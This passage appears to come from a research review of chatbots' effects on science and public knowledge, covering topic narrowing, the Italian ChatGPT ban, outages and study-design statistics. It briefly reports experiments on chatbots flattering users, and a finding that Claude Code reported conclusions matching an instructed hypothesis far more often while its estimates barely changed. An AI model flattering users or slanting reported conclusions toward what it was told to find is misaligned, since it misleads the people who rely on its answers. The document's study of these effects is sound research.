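In one study, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, but their papers covered a narrower range of topics. To measure that range, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculated how widely each batch of papers was spread. Batches of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of the space than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences studied and in more than 70% of their subfields.

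Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics, where researchers may duplicate each other's work without noticing. They found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data and was hardly related to a topic's popularity or funding. Research on the origin of life, for example, might have too few measurements for AI to be much use.

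The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a fall in the range of science as a whole. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so science could have broadened even while they clustered together. Some of the clustering may come from shared vocabulary, since many of these papers mention neural networks whatever their topic. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused the differences.

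*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI combined ideas in more novel ways and had more impact, although the benefits depended on how researchers used it. This finding is compatible with research crowding into the same areas, because each paper in a crowded area can still contain something new.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied tools much closer to ordinary chatbots. They looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. After an author's abstracts first showed such signs, the author's output rose relative to that of similar authors by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names, which fits the idea that chatbots help people who write in a second language.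 Such help would let more scientists take part, which could add variety. But authors who write more papers have more chances to trigger the detector, which may explain part of the increases.

Good writing became a poor guide to quality. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Peer reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would make it harder for unfamiliar ideas to be considered.

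But the authors' references became broader by several measures. After adopting AI, they were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were newer and slightly less well known. Records of visits to arXiv show a similar pattern. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people arriving from Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people arriving from Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. These findings are evidence against the fear that chatbots send everyone to the same famous works.

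A group can read a narrower range of work even when each member reads more widely. Suppose four scientists each read two papers, with no overlap, for a total of eight. If a chatbot instead led them all to the same three obscure papers, each scientist would read one more paper, but the group would read only three in total. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the kinds of works that people read and cited, but not how much different people's choices overlapped.

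*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, whether or not their authors had used AI. It compared random pairs of papers from each year to measure how much their words and scientific terms overlapped. Topics in physics and mathematics remained as varied as before. Computer science had been narrowing since 2015, as researchers converged on subjects such as deep learning, but the narrowing slowed slightly after 2021.

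Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, but most of the increase in similarity disappeared when researchers removed 105 common phrases from standard passages about licences, data and authors' contributions. The researchers attribute the rest to standard text that they missed, but they haven't shown this.

Chatbots had clearly changed the wording. Of the 14,484 words the team tracked, 796 became significantly more common after 2022 and 199 became less common. Use of "delve" surged until 2024 and then fell sharply. Someone studying only vocabulary could easily have mistaken these changes for a convergence of ideas.

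The comparison would detect a broad convergence but could miss the loss of rare topics, which Peterson fears. Two random papers share so few terms that their distance is already close to the maximum. If a topic that accounts for one paper in 1,000 vanished, the loss would affect only about 0.2% of the pairs and hardly change the average distance.

### From similar answers to similar people

If chatbots give similar answers, the people who use them may come to know and think similar things. Experiments on writing and brainstorming give this some support. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found that people's ideas became slightly more alike when they used AI. The effect was stronger when the task left less freedom.

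Whether AI makes people's ideas more alike depends partly on how they use it. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), the metaphors writers made up were most alike when AI supplied the ideas, but stayed varied when people had the ideas and AI only polished the wording. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues found in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) that AI improved people's essays, and that two assistants with different roles preserved more variety of ideas than one general assistant.

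AI doesn't always reduce variety in scientific analysis either. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared human research teams with Codex and Claude Code, two AI programs that write and run code. Each program used the same data as the human teams to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and repeated the whole analysis 20 times. Codex tried 18 statistical models per run and Claude Code tried 53, compared with 16 for the human teams. No model from either program exactly matched a human one, though the estimates were broadly similar to those of the human teams.

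In one sign of convergence, both programs departed from the human results in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into a single score, perhaps because they chose a more uniform set of questions. Telling Claude Code to look for supporting results also raised the share of its runs that backed the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, while its estimates barely changed. Researchers in a field could therefore use many methods and still report the same conclusion if they all gave their AI the same instruction.

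Similar answers could also spread without leaving any AI-written text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article unaided. An AI-text detector would not flag the article, although the list came from the model. Lists also become alike when journalists rely on Google's top results, so the relevant comparison is with how alike the lists would have been without chatbots.

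To link narrow chatbot answers to narrower human knowledge, researchers would need to show that people use those answers instead of more varied sources, that what different people know then overlaps more, and that the overlap remains when they work without the chatbot. They could randomly assign 300 trainee doctors to research a set of symptoms with one chatbot, a choice of several, or an ordinary search engine. A month later, the trainees would list possible causes from memory. The researchers would pool each group's answers, remove medically unsound causes so that mistakes didn't count as variety, and measure the variety of the rest with the Hill-Shannon index.

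They should also record which valid causes the chatbot left out. If its users' lists lacked those causes a month later but the search group's lists included them, the chatbot's narrow answers would be the likely reason. If the lists were equally varied in all three groups, the similarity of chatbots' answers would matter much less, at least for people who have other ways to learn about rare diseases.

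## How can the effect of chatbots be separated from everything else?

Whether a chatbot leaves people better or worse informed depends on what they would have done without it. Tappin compares this with drug trials. Researchers usually test a new drug against the existing treatment, because a drug that works better than a placebo may still be no better than what patients already take.

The experiments on flattery measure the effect of flattery, not the effect of having chatbots, because they compared flattering chatbots with chatbots that did not flatter. In one experiment, the chatbot that did not flatter had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and immoral. Without a flattering chatbot, few people would have taken a quarrel to one like that. Tappin suggests that many would have confided in a spouse or a friend, who might have taken their side even more readily.

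Comparisons of factual knowledge also give mixed results. In two experiments that Tappin describes, on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT ended up with views that were more accurate than those of people who looked nothing up, and about as accurate as those of people who searched the web. In comparisons with people who read scientific information written by experts, chatbot users were sometimes at least as well informed and sometimes less so. Most of these experiments used models that are now out of date.

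Suppose a chatbot gets 4 questions in 100 wrong. The table uses invented error rates for three sources it might replace.

| Replaced source | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Effect of switching to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook | 1 | 3 more wrong answers |
| A web search | 4 | No change |
| A rumour | 30 | 26 fewer wrong answers |

The net effect depends on how many people gave up each source. If 90% of users gave up textbooks and 10% gave up rumours, their old error rate was 3.9%, almost the same as the chatbot's. With a 95% to 5% split, the old rate was about 2.5%, so the chatbot does harm, and with an 80% to 20% split it was 6.8%, so the chatbot helps. Researchers who know the chatbot's error rate precisely but guess at this split could easily get the direction of the effect wrong.

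Web traffic records can help estimate which sources people would use without chatbots, but they miss conversations and books. Surveys depend on people's memories. The alternatives also change as chatbots spread. Tappin gives the example of a friend who might once have taken your call but is now busy with a chatbot. A programmer who gives up ChatGPT today can't return to the Stack Overflow of 2022, because few people still answer questions there. Taking the chatbot away from one person therefore doesn't recreate a world in which chatbots never spread.

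European law has the same gap. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative systems that lead people to harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made, but Tappin found no definition of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines.

### Trends and comparison groups

The simplest way to estimate what would have happened without chatbots is to extend the trend from before they came into use. If scores fell by 1 point a year before chatbots and have fallen by 3 points a year since, chatbots might be responsible for the extra 2 points a year, but so might anything else that changed at about the same time. This is why PISA's results can't establish whether chatbots lowered scores.

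Researchers can use a comparison group to subtract changes that affect everyone. In an invented example, School A let pupils use chatbots for homework and School B did not.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| School B | 64 | 63 | −1 |

Subtracting School B's change from School A's gives −4 − (−1) = −3 points, a calculation called difference-in-differences. It uses School B's fall of 1 point to estimate that School A would have scored 69 without chatbots, instead of 66. School B can be the weaker school without distorting the result, as long as both schools would have changed by the same amount without chatbots.

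Researchers can't observe whether that condition holds, but they can look at earlier years. If School A had already been losing 2 points a year more than School B, chatbots would account for only 1 of the 3 points. If the schools' trends matched before the change, the estimate is more believable, although something else could still have affected only one school in the same year.

The calculation can also go wrong when people start using chatbots at different times. Suppose one group started last year and its scores are still falling by 2 points a term. A second group starts now and also loses 2 points. A comparison of the two groups shows no difference, so chatbots appear harmless. Strömberg and colleagues avoided this by comparing each month's new users only with students who never started. A more conventional analysis of the same data, which mixed early and late users, gave a smaller overall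 loss.

Comparisons are more convincing when exposure to chatbots depends on something other than users' own choices. The ALEKS study used differences between tasks and between supervised and unsupervised tests. Companies also create differences when they release a product in some places before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied the petition website Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. The tool changed how people wrote petitions but did not make the petitions more successful. Trends in the four countries ran parallel again once Australians had the tool too, which makes an unrelated national event a less likely explanation for the change in writing.

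The researchers counted everyone with access to the tool as exposed, because software that detects AI writing is unreliable. This avoids misclassifying individual petitions, but it underestimates the tool's effect on the people who use it.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Sudden bans are useful quasi-experiments because users don't choose when they lose access. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored access four weeks later. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the ban to study 88,022 software developers on GitHub in Italy, France and Portugal, from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended.

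The team matched Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones who had similar profiles, earlier activity and programming languages. It then estimated a model that, leaving out a correction for public holidays, amounts to

expected actions = user × week × b × l.

The "user" term is a person's usual level of activity, and the "week" term accounts for whatever made developers in all three countries busier or quieter that week. The factor b applies only to Italians during the ban, and l only to Italians after it. Each equals 1 otherwise. A b of 0.936 means that Italians did 6.4% less than expected while ChatGPT was unavailable. The ranges in the table are margins of error calculated from the published results.

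| Activity | During the ban | In the four weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Producing code | −6.4% (−10% to −2%) | −0.7% (−6% to +5%) |
| Reviewing code, reporting problems and joining discussions | −2.8% (−9% to +4%) | +9.6% (0% to +20%) |
| Using new programming languages | −8.4% (−17% to +1%) | +1.3% (−9% to +12%) |

Before the ban, none of the weekly differences between the countries was statistically significant. The drop in code was largest among the newest quarter of users, at 15.2%.

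Bonabi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT increases productivity, knowledge sharing and the learning of new skills. The evidence for productivity is fairly good. The evidence for knowledge sharing is weaker, because Italians had ChatGPT before and after the ban, so the 9.6% rise is between two periods with access. If ChatGPT encouraged sharing, sharing should have fallen clearly during the ban, but it did not. Only one of the four later weeks differed significantly from the week before the ban. The researchers suggest that developers used the time they saved to help others, but this doesn't explain why they had not done so in March, before the ban.

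The result on new languages could also be due to chance. Even if it is real, a developer who publishes code in a new language may have had ChatGPT write it. Only a test taken without assistance could show whether the developer had learned the language.

Other researchers reached different conclusions from the same ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It found no overall effect on the amount or quality of work, but developers with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days without ChatGPT. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had reported a large fall in output.

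| Analysis | Period studied | Result for Italian developers |
|---|---|---|
| *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* | First working days of the ban | Output fell by about 50% for two days |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Four working days before and four after the ban began | No overall change; newer users did more |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Sixteen weeks | Output fell by 6.4%; newest users lost most |

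The different periods don't fully explain the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues also found a fall of about 8% in the first week, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The teams chose different comparison countries and defined inexperience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted actions.

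Kreitmeir and Raschky tested their result by pretending that the ban had begun a weekend earlier, and separately that it had happened before Easter 2022. Neither falsification test produced a similar pattern, so their result is not obviously an accident of the calendar. The longer study found the opposite, and its result is not obviously an accident of the calendar either. Someone who read only one of these papers would be far too confident about what the ban did.

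People can also get around bans. In the days after Italy's ban, Google searches there for VPNs jumped, as did use of the Tor network, both of which hide a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking only at the first week, but the jump occurred during that week. They also argue, based on the release dates of Google's, Meta's and Anthropic's models, that Italians had no other general-purpose chatbot to turn to. However, Microsoft had put a GPT-4 chatbot into Bing that February.

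Longer bans may be no better for isolating the effect of chatbots. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) searched preprints for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often and estimated that scientists had used it in about 12.6% of them by August 2023. Use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, such as China and Russia, than elsewhere. A study that treated those countries as unexposed would have chosen a control group that used ChatGPT more than the group it was compared with.

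The drop in output during a ban can also combine the loss of the chatbot's help with slow damage to users' own skills. Suppose a developer finished 10 tasks a week before chatbots, finishes 11 with one, and manages only 9 when it is banned. Output falls by two tasks, one because the chatbot's help is gone and one because the developer has lost skill. A long ban could separate the two effects, because a lost skill should gradually return with practice. In Italy, the weekly shortfalls in code were about 8%, 3%, 1% and 7%, which show no clear recovery, but four weeks may be too short.

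### When ChatGPT goes down

Service outages are shorter than bans, but there are more of them. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) uses 21 outages from 2023 and 2024, lasting between 16 minutes and six and a half hours, to study small investors in the American stock market. It compares trading during an outage with trading in the same shares at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

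Small investors made 6.3% fewer trades while ChatGPT was down. They also seemed to disagree more, since a single common pattern accounted for 11.4% of the variation in share prices across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% in normal periods. The researcher concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike. If those shared beliefs were wrong, this would be direct evidence of the correlated errors discussed earlier. Prices did tend to reverse a few days after heavy selling when ChatGPT was available, which suggests that investors had overreacted.

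Market news is unlikely to have caused the outages. OpenAI has published causes for 11 of them, including software bugs and a power failure at a data centre. A falsification test found no significant fall in trading on the day before each outage. But the outage study infers beliefs from trades and has no data on what anyone asked ChatGPT. It also cites a study of the Italian ban in which losing ChatGPT made investors' holdings more correlated. That seems to contradict the outage result, though it may describe the mix of shares within each portfolio rather than agreement between investors.

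An earlier study with the same design, *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), was more favourable to chatbots. It found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run. Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* reports that trading volume fell by about 6% during eight outages in 2023. Cheng told Lee that the benefit came when relatively few investors used ChatGPT, and might not last if everyone relied on the same tool and there was only "one voice in the market". Both studies could therefore be right for different levels of use.

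Researchers could use outages to study other kinds of public knowledge, for example by checking whether people ask more questions on forums or visit more Wikipedia pages while ChatGPT is down. But a two-hour outage can't reveal damage that built up over two years, because people's memories and habits hardly change in a few hours.

### Randomly giving or removing access

Random assignment gives the strongest evidence, especially when the comparison group does something realistic. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had people learn about a subject for eight days with either ChatGPT or Google Search. The ChatGPT group relied on the chatbot to select much of their information and felt less in control. The researchers also suspect that ChatGPT's conversational style led people to explore less widely. Comparing ChatGPT users with people who searched is fairer than comparing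 them with people who looked nothing up, because without ChatGPT most would probably have searched the web.

Taking chatbots away from users is now easier than finding people who have never used one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants. A browser extension blocked 36 websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Half of the 625 participants stopped for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group and was still less lonely two weeks after the study ended.

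Researchers could give similar participants unassisted tests to measure knowledge instead of loneliness, but they would face the same practical problems. The team had to screen 7,900 people to find 625. All the participants had said they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the results exclude people who would refuse. Of those in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% stayed off AI throughout. Before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. More of the two-week group may have stayed because they had an $80 bonus to wait for, while the others had less than $6.

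The team planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, but the effect it found was about 0.1 SD. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than a single comparison would have. Still, estimates that barely reach statistical significance are often larger than the true effect, so the trial needs repeating.

### Five complications

Even a good design can give the wrong answer if the groups are less different than they appear or if something else changes during the study.

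**Few people remain unexposed to chatbots, so it is hard to find a comparison group.** By June 2025, only about a fifth of the students in the Chinese panel said they had never used AI, and those students may differ from the rest in ways that surveys don't measure. Paying users to stop would create a better comparison group, but it wouldn't undo their earlier exposure, and at $40 a week it would cost $2,080 per person for a year, not including testing. Comparing heavy users with light users is cheaper, but their exposure differs less, so any effect would be smaller.

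**Chatbots can affect non-users through other people.** A pupil who doesn't use chatbots may have classmates who no longer discuss the homework, or a teacher who has made the exams easier. If users lose 5 points and their non-using classmates lose 2, comparing the two groups shows a loss of only 3. Strömberg and colleagues checked for this and found that non-users' scores were unrelated to how many of their classmates used AI. They also found a similar loss among users on county-wide exams, which teachers could not adjust for their own classes.

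Researchers can measure how chatbot use affects the people around users by randomly assigning whole schools or towns to different rules on chatbots, so that classmates and neighbours are in the same group. They could also vary the share of pupils assigned to use chatbots from school to school, and see whether non-users do worse where there are more users. Both designs need many schools or towns, and neither can isolate a town from the national press or the web.

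**Models change during the study.** A trial that began with one model may end with a much better one. Strömberg and colleagues saw adoption speed up when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models in September 2024 and January 2025. If students' scores fall more slowly in their second year of use, the students may have adapted, or the newer model may do less harm. Researchers could keep one version running throughout, but they would soon be studying a product that nobody else uses. It would be better to recruit a new group every six months and compare groups after the same length of use, though each group would have to be large enough to give a useful result by itself. Archived chatbot answers would help show what had changed between groups.

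**People who choose to use chatbots differ from those who don't.** In the Chinese data, boys were 2.5 percentage points more likely than girls to start using AI, and students from middle-income families were 11 percentage points more likely than the poorest. Compared with the weakest third of students, the strongest third were more likely to use AI and the middle third were less likely. Statistical adjustment can account for such differences only if someone has measured them.

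Researchers who can't force people to use or avoid chatbots can randomly offer some of them a free subscription or a lesson. They then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they took it up. To estimate the effect on people who changed their behaviour, they divide the difference in scores by the difference in use. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, about 70% of the students with access used AI and almost none of the others did. Dividing the immediate gain of 7.2 points by that difference gives a gain of about 10 points for those who used it, if access made no difference to the rest. If an offer changes the behaviour of only one person in five, the average difference is a fifth as large as it would be if everyone changed, and the study needs 25 times as many people to detect it.

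**Nobody recorded the early baselines.** Researchers can't go back to 2021 to test how patiently people read or how often they checked a source. They can still give an old exam to new students, or have markers grade essays from 2019 and 2026 without knowing the dates. They should process old and new material with the same software, since İlter's corrected audit shows how badly a faulty tool can distort a count. These comparisons are possible only where someone kept the old material. A baseline recorded now would already include several years of chatbot use, so it could reveal only further changes.

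### What research on social media suggests

People who study social media have faced many of these problems before. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, draw lessons from that work for harms that build up through repeated use of AI. They recommend keeping three kinds of evidence separate: how the system behaves, how people's use changes, and what happens to the people. Applied to public knowledge, the distinction looks like this:

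| Evidence | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| System behaviour | A chatbot confirms a user's mistake in 10 tests out of 100 | Whether users believe it |
| Pattern of use | Students ask for more finished answers than a year ago | Whether they know less |
| Outcome for people | The same students score lower without AI | Whether the chatbot caused it |

Li and colleagues illustrate the last gap with a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot and types of conversation. Neither made a significant difference to outcomes such as loneliness. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this is only an association because the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use. Lonely people might talk to chatbots more. Reporting only the association would have made the trial look like evidence of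 harm.

Cause and effect can also run in both directions. A student who does badly in chemistry might start asking a chatbot for answers, learn less, and rely on it more the next term. Repeated tests can show whether the poor results or the chatbot use came first, but Li and colleagues warn that the order of events alone doesn't establish the cause. To establish the cause, researchers would need to change one part of the cycle at random, as the classroom trials did by steering some students towards hints.

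Averages can hide harm too. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, social media use was associated with better moods in some adolescents, worse moods in others, and little or no difference in the rest. If chatbots raise half of a population's scores by 0.2 SD and lower the other half's by the same amount, the average doesn't change. Researchers can analyze groups separately if each has enough people. A study just large enough to detect an effect across all its participants would need four times as many to detect an effect of the same size in a subgroup that makes up a quarter of them.

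### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. In a comparison of two equal groups of n people, chance alone makes the difference between their average scores vary with a standard deviation of √(2/n), measured in SDs of individual scores. To meet both targets, the true difference d has to be 2.8 times as large as that. Rearranging d = 2.8 × √(2/n) gives

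n = 15.7 / d².

Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD therefore takes about 1,570 people in each group. Detecting a difference one-fifth that size, 0.02 SD, takes about 39,200 per group, or 25 times as many.

These figures assume that each person is independent of the others. Pupils in the same class share a teacher and tend to score alike. If researchers assign whole classes to use or avoid chatbots, they have to multiply n by

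1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of pupils in a class. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 pupils and an ICC of 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8. A class of 25 then provides as much information as about four unrelated pupils. The algebra is the same as Kohli's for language models that share errors.

If 30% of participants drop out, the researchers must also divide by 0.7 to have enough left at the end.

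| True difference | Independent people per group | Pupils in classes of 25 | With 30% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 174 | 1,010 | 1,450 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 9,100 | 13,000 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 | 227,000 | 325,000 |

Recruiting extra people makes up for the lost numbers, but not for the bias that arises when weaker pupils are more likely to leave.

An experiment that assigns whole schools or towns to different chatbot rules needs many of them, however many people live or study in each. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes at least 157 schools in each group. For towns, a fiftieth might be more realistic. That would still require at least 31 towns in each group, and few governments would let researchers set chatbot rules in 62 towns.

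Small trials that find no effect are weak evidence of safety. With 100 people in each group, a trial has only about an 11% chance of detecting a true loss of 0.1 standard deviations. Ten such trials could easily all find nothing significant even if the loss were real.

### Five years instead of one

Slow damage becomes easier to detect as it builds up. If chatbots lower knowledge by 0.02 SD a year, a one-year study needs 39,200 independent people in each group to detect the effect. After five years the difference has grown to 0.1 SD, and 1,570 are enough. If a tenth of the participants leave each year, 59% remain after five years, so the study has to start with about 2,660 in each group.

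The calculation works only if the loss keeps accumulating and the groups keep using chatbots differently. If the comparison group gradually starts using them and the final difference is 0.05 SD instead of 0.1, the study needs four times as many people. Five years is also a long time to wait for a warning, so a sensible compromise is to plan for five years, test everyone annually, and decide beforehand how large a loss would justify reporting early.

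Checking the data early and measuring many outcomes both make false alarms more likely. Suppose researchers track 20 unrelated indicators, such as reading scores, invented references and new forum questions, and chatbots have no effect on any of them. If each indicator has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the researchers check all 20 every year for five years and treat each check as a fresh test, they will almost certainly find something that looks like damage, and probably something that looks like a benefit too.

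One remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 indicators, the threshold for each is 0.25%, and the study needs about 1.9 times as many people to keep its power. Choosing two or three main indicators in advance requires fewer extra people. Researchers can still use the others to decide what to study next, but they should not treat a surprising change in one of them as a confirmed finding.

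The same problem arises when many people analyse one event. Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, and the improvement in newer developers' work remained significant. But at least three teams have looked for effects of the Italian ban, on outcomes ranging from programming to share portfolios. Some would probably have found an effect by chance, and no team can correct for tests that others ran and never published.

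Researchers should also decide in advance the smallest loss that would concern them. Suppose a study with about 8,900 independent people in each group finds a change of −0.01 SD, with a margin of error from −0.04 to +0.02. This makes a loss greater than 0.04 SD unlikely, though it doesn't prove that chatbots do no harm. If the researchers had announced a threshold of 0.05 SD, the result would be reassuring. Without a threshold, people could cite either the −0.04 as evidence of harm or the zero inside the margin as evidence of none.
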